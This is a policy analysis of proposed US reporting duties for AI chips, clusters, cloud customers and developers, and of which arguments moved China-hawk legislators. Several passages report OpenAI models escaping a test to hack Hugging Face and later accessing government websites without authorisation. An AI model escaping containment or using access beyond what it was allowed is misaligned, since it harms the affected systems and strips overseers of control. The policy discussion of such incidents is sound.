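The Center for Data Innovation worried especially about open-source AI and asked BIS to adjust the reports for it. A loose group of volunteers may have no legal department, but somebody has to pay for a training run large enough to require reporting, and a law could put the reporting duty on whoever rents or owns the chips rather than on every contributor.

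Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI opposed mandatory reporting in its comments on the rule. Critics may find this suspicious, since large companies sometimes welcome burdens that hurt smaller rivals. Bullock offers a simpler explanation, that the leading labs had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. The companies' lack of opposition is consistent with both explanations. A federal law could also save companies of every size some work. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for AI developers, so they would not have to follow different rules in each state.

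### Government files as a target

Chinese hackers have broken into the Commerce Department, which would keep the reports. The Washington Post reported in October 2006 that hackers working through Chinese servers had attacked BIS, which had to replace hundreds of computers. BIS said it had no evidence that they had taken data. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major hacks, reported in 2024 that a group linked to the Chinese government had read Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email in 2023. The group had obtained a key to Microsoft's cloud email service and used it against 22 organizations, including the State Department.

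The year after that intrusion, BIS proposed that companies email it their quarterly notices. CCIA asked for a safer channel. In a letter to Secretary Raimondo, the Chamber asked BIS to keep the reports secure.

How much a spy would gain depends on what is in the reports. The location and size of a large cluster would reveal little, since Epoch AI already publishes estimates of both. A description of how each lab guards its model weights would be far more useful. A hacker who wants that information today has to break into the labs one at a time, whereas a single government file could show which of 15 labs was easiest to steal from. Red-team results are also sensitive, because they could show which unreleased model was most worth stealing.

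The labs already store the weights, and their defenses are probably not strong enough to stop a determined state. A theft from Commerce would therefore add to an existing danger rather than create a new one. Still, collecting information on every lab's weaknesses in one place with a history of intrusions is a strange way to protect American models.

#### Possible safeguards

The confidentiality rule in the Defense Production Act binds officials but does nothing to stop a hacker.

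Storing the reports on a classified network would help a great deal, because such networks have no direct connection to the internet. However, only people with security clearances could read the reports. Officials could receive them on paper or by courier, since 15 companies filing a few times a year do not need a website. A Commerce analyst comparing a report with a chipmaker's sales would also have to work on the classified network.

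Aggregated figures are safe to share more widely, but they lose most of their value to officials. Officials cannot warn the weakest lab if they know only the average, and they cannot find a missing batch of chips in a national total. Aggregation works better for Congress and the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, yearly reports to Congress would combine safety incidents and leave out names. With so few companies, readers may still guess the names.

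CCIA's request for "data minimization", which means collecting only what officials need, is more promising. BIS could ask whether a lab caps outgoing traffic from the machines that hold its weights, without asking for a diagram of the network. It could also send someone to read the most sensitive documents at the company instead of collecting them. The FRONTIER Act already lets a large developer impose such conditions on its auditor, including a ban on taking notes or removing documents.

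Other parts of the FRONTIER Act would spread sensitive information. The Under Secretary would have to restrict incident reports and quarterly risk summaries to staff who need them, but any state attorney general could opt in to receive copies. Hackers could then target up to 50 more offices. Congress could instead let the states know that a report exists and allow them to read it in Washington.

### Whether reporting leads to control

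Opponents also fear that reporting will lead to a rule requiring companies to get permission before training frontier models. Once the government has a list of AI companies, staff to read their reports and a legal definition of a frontier model, Congress could add that requirement with a short amendment. Supporters have given opponents some reason for this fear. Bullock, who favored the 2024 rule, called it "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models".

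The FRONTIER Act shows how lawmakers can add other obligations to a reporting duty. In August, a month after the bill was introduced, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

But the government's most forceful intervention against an American AI company in 2026 did not depend on a reporting law at all.

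#### The June letter to Anthropic

On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the flaws found that way were minor and that other public models could find them too. Because the company could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, it switched off both models for everyone.

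Kessler confirmed in July that the order was a letter from the Commerce Department. It was an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs an export license for a particular product. Kessler said that such letters, unlike license applications, do not need sign-off from other departments, and that this one had not gone through interagency review.

The order's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "novel and uncertain" and explains that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries but applied it to all foreigners. It is also unclear whether a person who gets an answer from a model has received an export.

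Commerce loosened the order in stages. In a June 26 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Lutnick kept the right to change the license requirements. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to conditions, including proactively detecting and addressing security risks.

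For 18 days, Anthropic needed the government's permission to offer its best models to foreigners, under a law written for exports. This weakens the claim that reporting leads to control, because officials can impose control without it. It also weakens a common argument for reporting, that officials who know more will act more calmly, because Anthropic says it had spent the weeks before Fable's launch testing the safeguards with the US government.

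Companies are now under pressure to share information even without mandatory reporting. A Democratic congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that BIS can restrict the spread of a company's models if the company ignores the administration's voluntary process. For a company that dislikes mandatory reports, the alternative is this arrangement, in which the rules are unwritten and a company that stays silent may be penalized with a letter like Anthropic's.

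#### The power to suspend models

The FRONTIER Act would give the government an explicit power to stop a model, and reports made under the Act could lead it to use that power. If a licensed independent organization found that a very large developer's model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

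| | The June 2026 letter | An order under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to the company | None | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent |
| Reasons | No specific details, according to Anthropic | A preliminary basis at first, then written findings |
| Duration | Until further notice | Up to 45 days, then periods of up to 90 days |
| Hearing | None offered in advance | On request, with a decision within 30 days |

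The procedure is fairer than the June letter, but the power is broad. The Secretary can renew a 90-day order any number of times, with new findings each time. Courts cannot review the first 45-day order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring ten years in prison.

The definition of the danger is also loose. An "imminent catastrophic risk" is a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Read literally, a risk can be imminent even if the catastrophe is not close. A Secretary could argue that any model able to break into well-defended networks meets that test today. Congress could prevent this by requiring that the harm itself be likely within a short time.

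On the other hand, the bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would partly limit letters like the one Anthropic received, but Commerce could cite concerns about foreign military intelligence instead of a catastrophe, in which case the clause might not apply.

Hawks who fear licensing have a real objection to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, but not to its reporting duties. Congress could pass the reporting duties without the orders, though it would then also lose the limit on what the President can do by other means.

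#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raises a different fear, that the government will use security powers to punish a company. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop its ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to take its technology if it refused.

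Anthropic refused to lift the restrictions. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on February 27, according to *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026).

The dispute did not involve a compute report. But a developer report could have helped the Pentagon, because it would list who holds a model's weights and describe how the company controls them. An executive who has watched the case has good reason to ask how else the government might use the company's answers.

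#### Limits on how officials use reports

Congress can answer that question by limiting in the law how the reports may be used. OpenAI asked for such a limit in 2024, when it urged that BIS use the reports for the "sole purpose" of ensuring safe, reliable and effective AI. The AI Incident Reporting Act bars the use of companies' own reports to regulate them, with an exception for national security and public safety. The FRONTIER Act has no such bar.

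Officials cited national security in both of Anthropic's cases, so the exception in the incident bill would probably have overridden the bill's bar each time. The bar may also not cover actions like the Pentagon's, because a decision about which suppliers the military trusts is arguably not regulation.

A stronger clause would name the uses it forbids, including purchasing decisions and export letters to the company that filed the report. It would still let officials warn other companies and investigate theft. If a report revealed an emergency, officials could act only through a procedure with written reasons and a deadline. A later Congress could change this clause, as it could any other, but it could just as easily create a licensing system from scratch.

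### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw its rule, arguing that there was no emergency in AI that could justify using a Korean War law. Several prominent Republicans made similar criticisms of Biden's order.

BIS relied on Section 705, the part of the Act that lets the President demand information from companies. Past administrations had mostly used it for one-off surveys that ended in a written assessment, and BIS had surveyed the AI industry in 1994. Bullock explains that the rule was new because the AI reports would have continued indefinitely. President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, had raised a similar criticism when he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, warning that using Section 705 in peacetime could "intrude inappropriately" on the people who own and work in American businesses.

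Bullock nonetheless considers the legal objection weak, and the text of Section 705 supports that view. It does not limit the government to one-off surveys or to weapons production. Congress has widened the definition of national defense to include homeland security and critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used the Act for other purposes, such as sending natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. Critics have a stronger case when they argue that the law was a poor choice than when they argue that the rule was illegal.

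The Pentagon's threat strengthened that argument. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, points out that Biden used only the Act's power to gather information, while Hegseth was probably threatening to use its power to compel production, which is far more coercive than the reports Republicans had called overreach. The two powers are connected because Section 705 lets officials collect information to administer the rest of the Act. Under a reporting rule based on the Act, an official could use a list of clusters to decide whose chips to commandeer.

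Some hawks might welcome that in a war, but it would make companies less candid in peacetime. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy bipartisan support for it and weaken the country's position against China, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

A new statute would avoid the dispute over whether Congress had approved the reports. It would also make the reporting requirement more durable. When Rozenshtein wrote in February, the Act was due to expire in September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. But a new law would have to copy the Act's confidentiality rule, or companies would be worse off than under the 2024 proposal.

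### Which kinds of report survive the objection

The competitiveness objection is weakest against incident reports. A company files one only when something has gone wrong, so the routine burden is close to zero, and the theft of a frontier model would damage America's lead far more than the reporting requirement would. The reports are sensitive because they describe how an attacker got in, so they should go to a classified system. Officials should not be able to use them to punish a company for admitting a theft.

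The objection is also weak against chip-transfer records. Sellers already have invoices, and the records contain nothing about how a model works. They would reveal who is buying how many chips, which competitors would like to know, but much of that becomes visible once a data center is built. The fixed cost would be hardest on small resellers, so the form has to be short. The benefit is limited to chips that smugglers buy inside the United States, but it is enough to justify the small cost of a short form.

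Customer reports could cost American cloud companies some business. In their response to the 2024 cloud proposal, Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported identity checks but advised against monitoring foreign customers' AI models until allies had adopted matching rules. Without such rules, customers who don't want to be reported on can move to a foreign provider. This concern is weaker for Chinese developers than it was in 2024, because data centers abroad now need a license to serve them with large numbers of American chips. Many hawks also want American companies to lose those customers.

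Reports limited to large orders would not cover most customers like a German bank, although every customer would still have to prove its identity. SIIA (2024), a software industry group, argued that the cloud proposal conflicts with the Stored Communications Act, and Congress would have to settle that problem too.

Developer reports are the most expensive kind and the most attractive to spies, but officials can also learn from them about powerful models that a company has not released. A short report that states that a model exists, where the company trained it and on how many chips, and whether it has shown dangerous abilities would keep most of that benefit. Full test results and descriptions of security would stay at the company for officials to inspect. The long questionnaire that BIS planned in 2024 is much harder to defend while Commerce can store the answers only on its ordinary networks.

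The cluster report, as Biden's order described it, costs the least to prepare but is the hardest to justify. For the largest sites, a report of location and computing power would mostly replace Epoch AI's estimates with exact figures. It would not expose a theft of model weights, and the thresholds are too high to catch a typical smuggler. It could reveal a reportable cluster hidden inside a larger data center, but a customer or developer report would usually reveal that too, along with who was using the cluster. Unless owners also had to name their largest tenants and report how many chips they had not yet switched on, the government would get very little even for $67,000 a year per company.

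## Which arguments have moved security-minded legislators

China hawks in Congress have been much more willing to impose requirements on American companies that sell chips abroad than on those that train AI models. By December 8, 2026, leaders of both chambers had agreed on a defense bill that would restrict chip exports and make businesses track their chips. By then, neither chamber had passed a bill requiring American AI developers to report on their models. The Republicans who sponsored such bills after 2024 mostly gave reasons other than China, such as human control over AI or distrust of large technology companies.

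### What counts as being moved

The clearest sign that an argument worked would be a legislator who opposed a measure, then changed position and gave the argument as the reason. Hardly anyone in this debate has done this, so most of the evidence is weaker. Sponsoring a bill doesn't show that an argument persuaded the sponsor, who may have believed in the bill all along or may not expect it to pass. Stated reasons help, but congressional offices choose them to suit their audience.

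Votes can also be a poor guide to what legislators think. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and the majority included Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had championed the freeze.

Votes on the annual defense bill are an even worse guide to members' views on chips. When the House passed its version by 216 to 212 in July 2026, most Democrats voted no because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The final text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), runs to more than 4,000 pages and also covers forests, water projects and the State Department, so a member could vote for it without caring about chips. Committee votes on single bills are more informative, as are decisions by the few people who choose what goes into the defense bill.

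### Nine bills

| Bill | Main Republican sponsor | Kind of report | Whose conduct | Mandatory? | Reason given | Status on December 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Mitt Romney | Developer, customer and chip-sale reports | American companies and their foreign customers | Yes | AI that helps with weapons or cyberattacks | Lapsed in January 2025 |
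| Remote Access Security Act (2025) | Mike Lawler | None directly, but licenses would require customer checks | Foreign | If Commerce requires licenses | China rents chips it cannot buy | House passed it 369–22 in January 2026; the defense bill has a related provision |
| Chip Security Act (2025) | Tom Cotton, Bill Huizenga | Checks on where exported chips are | Foreign | Yes | Smuggling | Unanimous in House committee; in the defense bill |
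| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Josh Hawley | Developer report | American | Yes | Security, civil liberties, jobs | Referred to committee |
| GAIN AI Act (2025) | Jim Banks | Chip seller's certification | Sales to China and similar countries | Yes | American buyers should come first | Left out of last year's defense bill |
| AI Overwatch Act (2025) | Brian Mast, Jim Banks | Government's notice to Congress of chip sales | Sales to China and similar countries | Yes | China should not get the best chips | 42–2 in House committee; in the defense bill |
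| Cloud Security Act (2026) | John Moolenaar backs it | Customer report | Foreign | No | Adversaries misuse American cloud services | Introduced |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (2026) | Nathaniel Moran | Incident report | American | Yes | Officials must know when something goes wrong | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin | Developer and incident reports | American | Yes | National rules for the largest developers | No House vote by mid-September |

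Any of these bills that have not become law will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors would then have to start again with a Democratic majority in the House.

The defense bill is the last chance this year for the chip measures. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported on December 8, in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that the House could vote within days. They describe provisions on congressional review of chip exports, chip tracking, and the MATCH Act, which would press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. None of the AI measures they describe would require American developers to report on their models.

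One provision of the bill could still lead to a kind of compute reporting. Chris McGuire, a White House official under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would make the Commerce Department require a license for remote access to AI chips. Cloud companies would then have to identify their customers. If the requirement also covers chips in the United States, it would close the gap that BIS's November rule seems to have left.

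#### Romney's bill

The most complete attempt to justify compute reporting on national-security grounds predates the current Congress. In April 2024, Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and three colleagues published a plan to guard against AI that could help an enemy carry out biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. The plan would have required companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing hardware to report large purchases and uses and to check their customers, especially foreign ones. Developers would have had to notify the government before training a frontier model.

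The bill that followed in December would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for these dangers before release. Its sponsors were not newcomers to security. Jack Reed, a Democrat, chaired the Armed Services Committee, and both Angus King, an independent, and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, sat on the Intelligence Committee. (Nathaniel Moran, who wrote the incident bill, is a House member from Texas.)

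This is some evidence that the security argument can persuade people who know the threats well, but it is limited, because Cotton sat on the same Intelligence Committee and did not sponsor the bill. The bill also never came to a vote. Romney introduced it about two weeks before that Congress ended, then retired. None of the later bills in the table would collect reports from chip sellers, cloud companies and developers together.

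#### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, on September 29, 2025. The bill would set up a testing program in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. According to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, the program would collect data on how likely a model is to escape control or be used as a weapon by an adversary. Developers would have to submit information and could not release a model until they had complied. The Energy Secretary would also recommend to Congress each year a system of federal oversight.

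The bill applies above 10^26 operations, like the other proposals, but it would let the department ask for far more than BIS planned to collect in 2024. A developer would have to hand over a model's code, training data and weights on request. A hawk worried about Chinese hackers has good reason to object, because they could steal the weights from the government too. Testing models on the developer's own machines would avoid giving the government a copy.

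### What the chip hawks support

Moolenaar, Banks, Cotton, Huizenga and Mast are among the Republicans who have done the most for the chip bills. None of them is the main sponsor of a bill requiring American developers to report on their models.

Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has come closest to proposing a domestic reporting duty with the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspicious customers. Although these companies are American, Moolenaar is concerned about foreign conduct. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that when Congress began to investigate Nvidia in November 2026, Moolenaar said Congress needed to understand possible chip diversion and what Chinese intelligence might have learned.

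Senator Banks of Indiana wrote the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers first chance at chips that a seller wants to send to China. The bill is meant to help American AI companies, so Banks may be reluctant to place new obligations on them. But he could also decide that a lab with first claim on scarce chips should give the government some information in return.

Senator Cotton of Arkansas introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate, and Representative Huizenga of Michigan introduced it in the House with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Cotton also chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the committee's chair would be one of ten members of Congress to hear about a serious theft of model weights. This gives Cotton a practical reason to support an incident report, separate from any reasons for the rest of the bill.

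Mast, a Florida Republican, chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee and has shown the most interest in disclosure. He made the H200 export licenses public and, in the same month, joined two other chairmen in asking Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for an interview. Both actions concern chip sales and the officials who approve them.

All five have supported measures that protect chips or keep foreigners from using them. It is unclear what they would accept at home, and the lack of a domestic bill is not evidence that they oppose one. Several of the chip measures put heavy duties on American companies, and these members backed them despite an objection much like the one AI developers raise. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, argued that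 the measures could undermine American competitiveness. The legislators were evidently willing to accept that risk when the customer a company might lose was Chinese. Reporting on a model that stays in the United States involves no such customer, so advocates have to show some other way the reporting would hurt China or protect America.

### What a hawkish analyst asks for

David Feith, a former official on President Trump's National Security Council, set out a full hawkish program for the Senate Banking Committee on June 11, 2026. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, called computing power the likely "decisive factor" in the contest with China and asked Congress to pass six bills:

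- the AI Overwatch Act, for chips sold directly to China;
- the Chip Security Act, for smuggling;
- the Remote Access Security Act, for rented chips;
- the MATCH Act, for chipmaking equipment;
- the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, for distillation;
- the Chip EQUIP Act, which would keep equipment from foreign adversaries out of American chip factories that receive public money.

The list does not include domestic compute reporting, and Feith saw no inconsistency in that. When asked, in effect, whether export controls fit with light regulation at home, Feith answered that free enterprise has never required America to sell its most sensitive technology to hostile powers. Feith compared this technology to rockets, which America would not have sold to the Soviet Union.

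Feith's testimony also made its case without the data that reporting would provide. To show America's lead, it cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300 chips in 2026, while the Chinese company Huawei would produce between 62,000 and 160,000, or about 1% to 2% of the American figure. Feith's argument would be just as strong if the American number were wrong by a fifth. Advocates who tell hawks that Washington needs an exact count of American chips are therefore offering to improve a figure that hawks already find good enough.

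Three of Feith's other requests are more promising for compute reporting.

Feith described a gap in the export rules that apparently let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia buy servers containing Blackwell chips for months, until BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026. He wanted a "full accounting" of what companies shipped and to whom. A standing record of chip transfers, including transfers of exported chips, would have contained much of that information. Without one, Congress has to reconstruct the sales with help from BIS, which left the gap in its rules, and from companies that may have used it.

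Feith's examples of places where Chinese companies can rent chips include Ashburn, Virginia, a center of the American data center industry. This gives hawks an argument for monitoring customers of data centers inside the United States without claiming that American developers are dangerous. The argument supports reporting on foreign renters, although Feith asked only for the power to control their access.

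Feith wanted Commerce to use its powers over foreign technology to secure the AI data centers that companies are building in the United States. The concern is that someone could tamper with or remotely control Chinese hardware in them, including power inverters, transformers and the optical parts that connect servers. Officials cannot check for such parts unless they know which data centers exist and what is in them. A cluster report that listed foreign equipment would give them that information. This may be the best hawkish case for the cluster report, which otherwise offers the government little. However, the 2024 proposal did not list hardware suppliers among its topics, and Feith did not ask for a report.

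### The Republicans who want duties at home

Hawley has a hawkish record, including a January 2025 bill to cut off most American cooperation with China on AI. But China was not the main reason he gave for the testing program. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), the release from his office, begins by complaining that the risks of "Big Tech" products grow "unchecked and underreported". It lists national security, civil liberties and labor protections together as things Congress must not neglect. It is unclear from the release which of the three mattered most, and all three may have been included to attract different supporters.

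Nathaniel Moran's case is more revealing, because Moran sits on the House committee on China and the AI Incident Reporting Act covers the theft of model weights. Moran could have presented the bill as a defense against Chinese spies, but *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Moran's office, does not mention China. Moran argued that AI should flourish but "not without human oversight", that the rule of law should apply to it, and that officials need information to act quickly when something goes wrong. The text gives more space to models that evade their operators or speed up AI research than to theft.

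Concern about China may still have influenced Moran privately, and this was only one release. It includes a competitive argument from Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Beall said the bill would extend America's lead in AI, and praised Moran for "leading a new vanguard of AI policy in the Republican Party" without dictating how companies innovate. That reassurance comes from a supporter, while the sponsor's own theme is loss of control. If this is how a Republican on the China committee expects to win votes for an incident report, the argument about stolen weights does not yet have much influence in Congress, although it best fits hawks' concerns.

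Obernolte, a California Republican, has instead long argued that Congress should write one set of AI rules so that companies do not face a separate set in each state. The FRONTIER Act would do this for transparency, audits and incident reports, giving developers relief from state laws in exchange for federal duties. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that the bill's sponsors took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Franklin defends the bill by saying that it concerns a "handful of companies", which responds to the complaint about burdens but does not mention an adversary.

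It is somewhat unclear whether the FRONTIER Act has cleared committee. In late August, Kelley reported, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still asking for a committee to take it up in September. On September 17, Saxena described a measure with the same three duties in an article on eleven AI bills that had cleared committee. If the FRONTIER Act was one of the eleven, the committee must have approved it within those few weeks.

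### Cruz and the White House

Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which received the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. He argues that America will beat China by building AI faster, and that heavy rules would leave it where Europe is now. His policy model is the 1990s internet, which grew under light federal regulation. In September 2025, he introduced a bill to let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules.

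The argument has some force against a bill like Hawley's, because a developer could not release its model until it had complied, and a delay of weeks is expensive. It has much less force against the AI Incident Reporting Act, under which a company with no incidents files nothing. Europe's position in AI does not show what a reporting duty alone would do, because Europe also differs from America in investment, energy prices and the size of its technology companies.

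The White House also warned in 2025 that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, according to Axios. It sent Congress a blueprint for federal AI legislation in March 2026, but no framework had come out of committee by August, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026). On September 19, Trump promised that the administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth.

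#### The voluntary accord

Ten days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord on frontier AI with Trump. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that the teams and auditors must be in place by December 31, and that minimum standards for the controls are due a month later.

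A hawk who dislikes regulation can cite the accord as an alternative to mandatory reporting. If the auditors examine how each lab guards its weights, they could find weaknesses that a report to BIS might also have exposed. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can leave it, and the terms that Lau and colleagues describe don't give officials a list of chips, customers or training runs. Of the eight companies that own the largest American AI data centers, only Google, Meta and SpaceXAI signed. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Fluidstack did not, although their buildings hold a large share of the country's AI chips.

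In September, Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". The accord later that month shows that his administration nevertheless came to accept a role for outside auditors, as long as Congress did not impose them.

### Whether events did more than arguments

#### The Nvidia scandal

On Sunday, November 8, 2026, Jensen Huang admitted to an affair. News reports identified the woman as Alice Huang, who had been an executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation over missing chips, and whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, was back as chief executive by early December, and told senators in Huang (2026), *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he had never given her sensitive or confidential information.

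The chip bills predated the scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI Overwatch Act in January and the Chip Security Act in March. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported on September 30 that the Overwatch Act had been part of the defense bill since July, and that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the export provisions. In March, Banks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already asked Commerce to suspend or reconsider Nvidia's China licenses. The day after Huang's admission, they said it made their concerns "even more urgent".

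The scandal probably helped the bills survive. On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The best example of a changed position is Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Scott first signaled support for the chip bills on December 3, the day Huang testified to the committee. Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval the bills needed to enter the final text.

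Feith had made the case for the same bills to Scott's committee almost six months earlier. If the arguments alone had been enough, Scott could have endorsed the bills in the summer. The year-end deadline is another possible cause, since a chairman can delay a decision on the defense bill only until its drafters need an answer. Scott may have weighed both.

Nvidia's position on smuggling also changed, though this had little to do with the affair. Until prosecutors brought smuggling cases last year, Huang and Nvidia had argued that no smuggling was taking place. At the December hearing, Huang told Scott that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). In his written statement, Huang added that no company can stop smuggling alone, and that Nvidia has developed technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect it. Opponents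 of chip tracking can no longer say there is no problem to solve, and they will find it harder to say that nothing technical can be done.

The smuggling argument is therefore the most likely to have moved hawks. Prosecutors could support its factual premise with indictments, and the argument won committee votes before anybody in Congress was talking about the affair. The scandal then weakened the bills' chief opponent. Last year the GAIN AI Act was dropped from the defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it, and a repeat was quite possible. Even in November, The Straits Times quoted Chris MacKenzie, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that the remaining hurdle was the White House, which would now face consequences for siding with Nvidia.

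None of this applies easily to reports by AI developers, since the scandal concerned a chip seller and a customer that placed the chips in Southeast Asia. It may help a future proposal for chip-transfer records, because it led members of both parties to demand to know what Nvidia sold to whom.

#### Models that escaped their tests

The other dramatic event of 2026 came in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked the platform Hugging Face. Moran's bill came three weeks before the escape, so the escape cannot explain it. The FRONTIER Act appeared two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, but its sponsors had drawn it from an existing proposal. The legislator who visibly responded was Subramanyam, a Democrat, who wanted to add rules on containing models.

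More incidents followed in September, including unauthorized access by OpenAI's models to US government websites. If loss of control were going to persuade many Republicans, it should have done so that month. Some did act. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, prepared a bill for an AI "kill switch" (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*), and Hawley also had a safety bill. But Lau and colleagues report that senators expected neither bill to advance, and that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The Senate usually fast-tracks bills by unanimous consent, so a single senator can stop one by objecting. The block is therefore evidence of determined opposition, but not necessarily of majority opposition.

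Near the end of the month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the dangers of AI were unlikely to move Congress or Trump before the November elections. The incidents seem to have had more effect on the companies and the White House, which produced the accord, than on votes in Congress.

#### Jobs and large technology companies

Fear of job loss and dislike of large technology companies explain Hawley's position at least as well as national security does. In November 2025, Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to make large companies tell the Labor Department about layoffs caused by AI. Like the testing program, the bill would require American companies to disclose what AI is doing, and it has nothing to do with China.

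These motives could win compute reporting some votes that the China argument cannot, because they apply to American companies regardless of their customers' nationality. They could also lose votes, since a hawk who sees Anthropic and Google as national assets may distrust a reporting duty whose loudest Republican supporter wants to rein in Big Tech. Legislators with these motives would also want different reports. Someone worried about jobs wants to know where companies use AI in place of workers, and a list of chips or training runs would not help much with that.

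### A data-center report on environmental grounds

The bill that came closest to requiring reports on AI clusters was introduced by Democrats who were not making a security argument. Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Nanette Barragán of California introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act on June 8, 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the bill would require the operator of any AI facility above 50 megawatts to report the facility's environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. The 2024 version made reporting voluntary. Ed Markey of Massachusetts sponsors the Senate version, and he and its four cosponsors are all Democrats.

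The environmental bill's threshold is close to the one BIS proposed for security reasons. A cluster of Rubin chips just large enough to report under the 2024 proposal, counted in 16-bit operations, would need a little over 60 megawatts, so the bill would cover its facility. The bill would also cover equally fast clusters of older chips, because they need more power.

If the reports gave a facility's electricity use, officials could estimate its computing power more accurately than Epoch AI can from photographs of cooling equipment. The reports would not have to include the number of chips, who rents them or which models they train. The agency would publish everything except confidential business information, so analysts in Beijing could make the same estimate.

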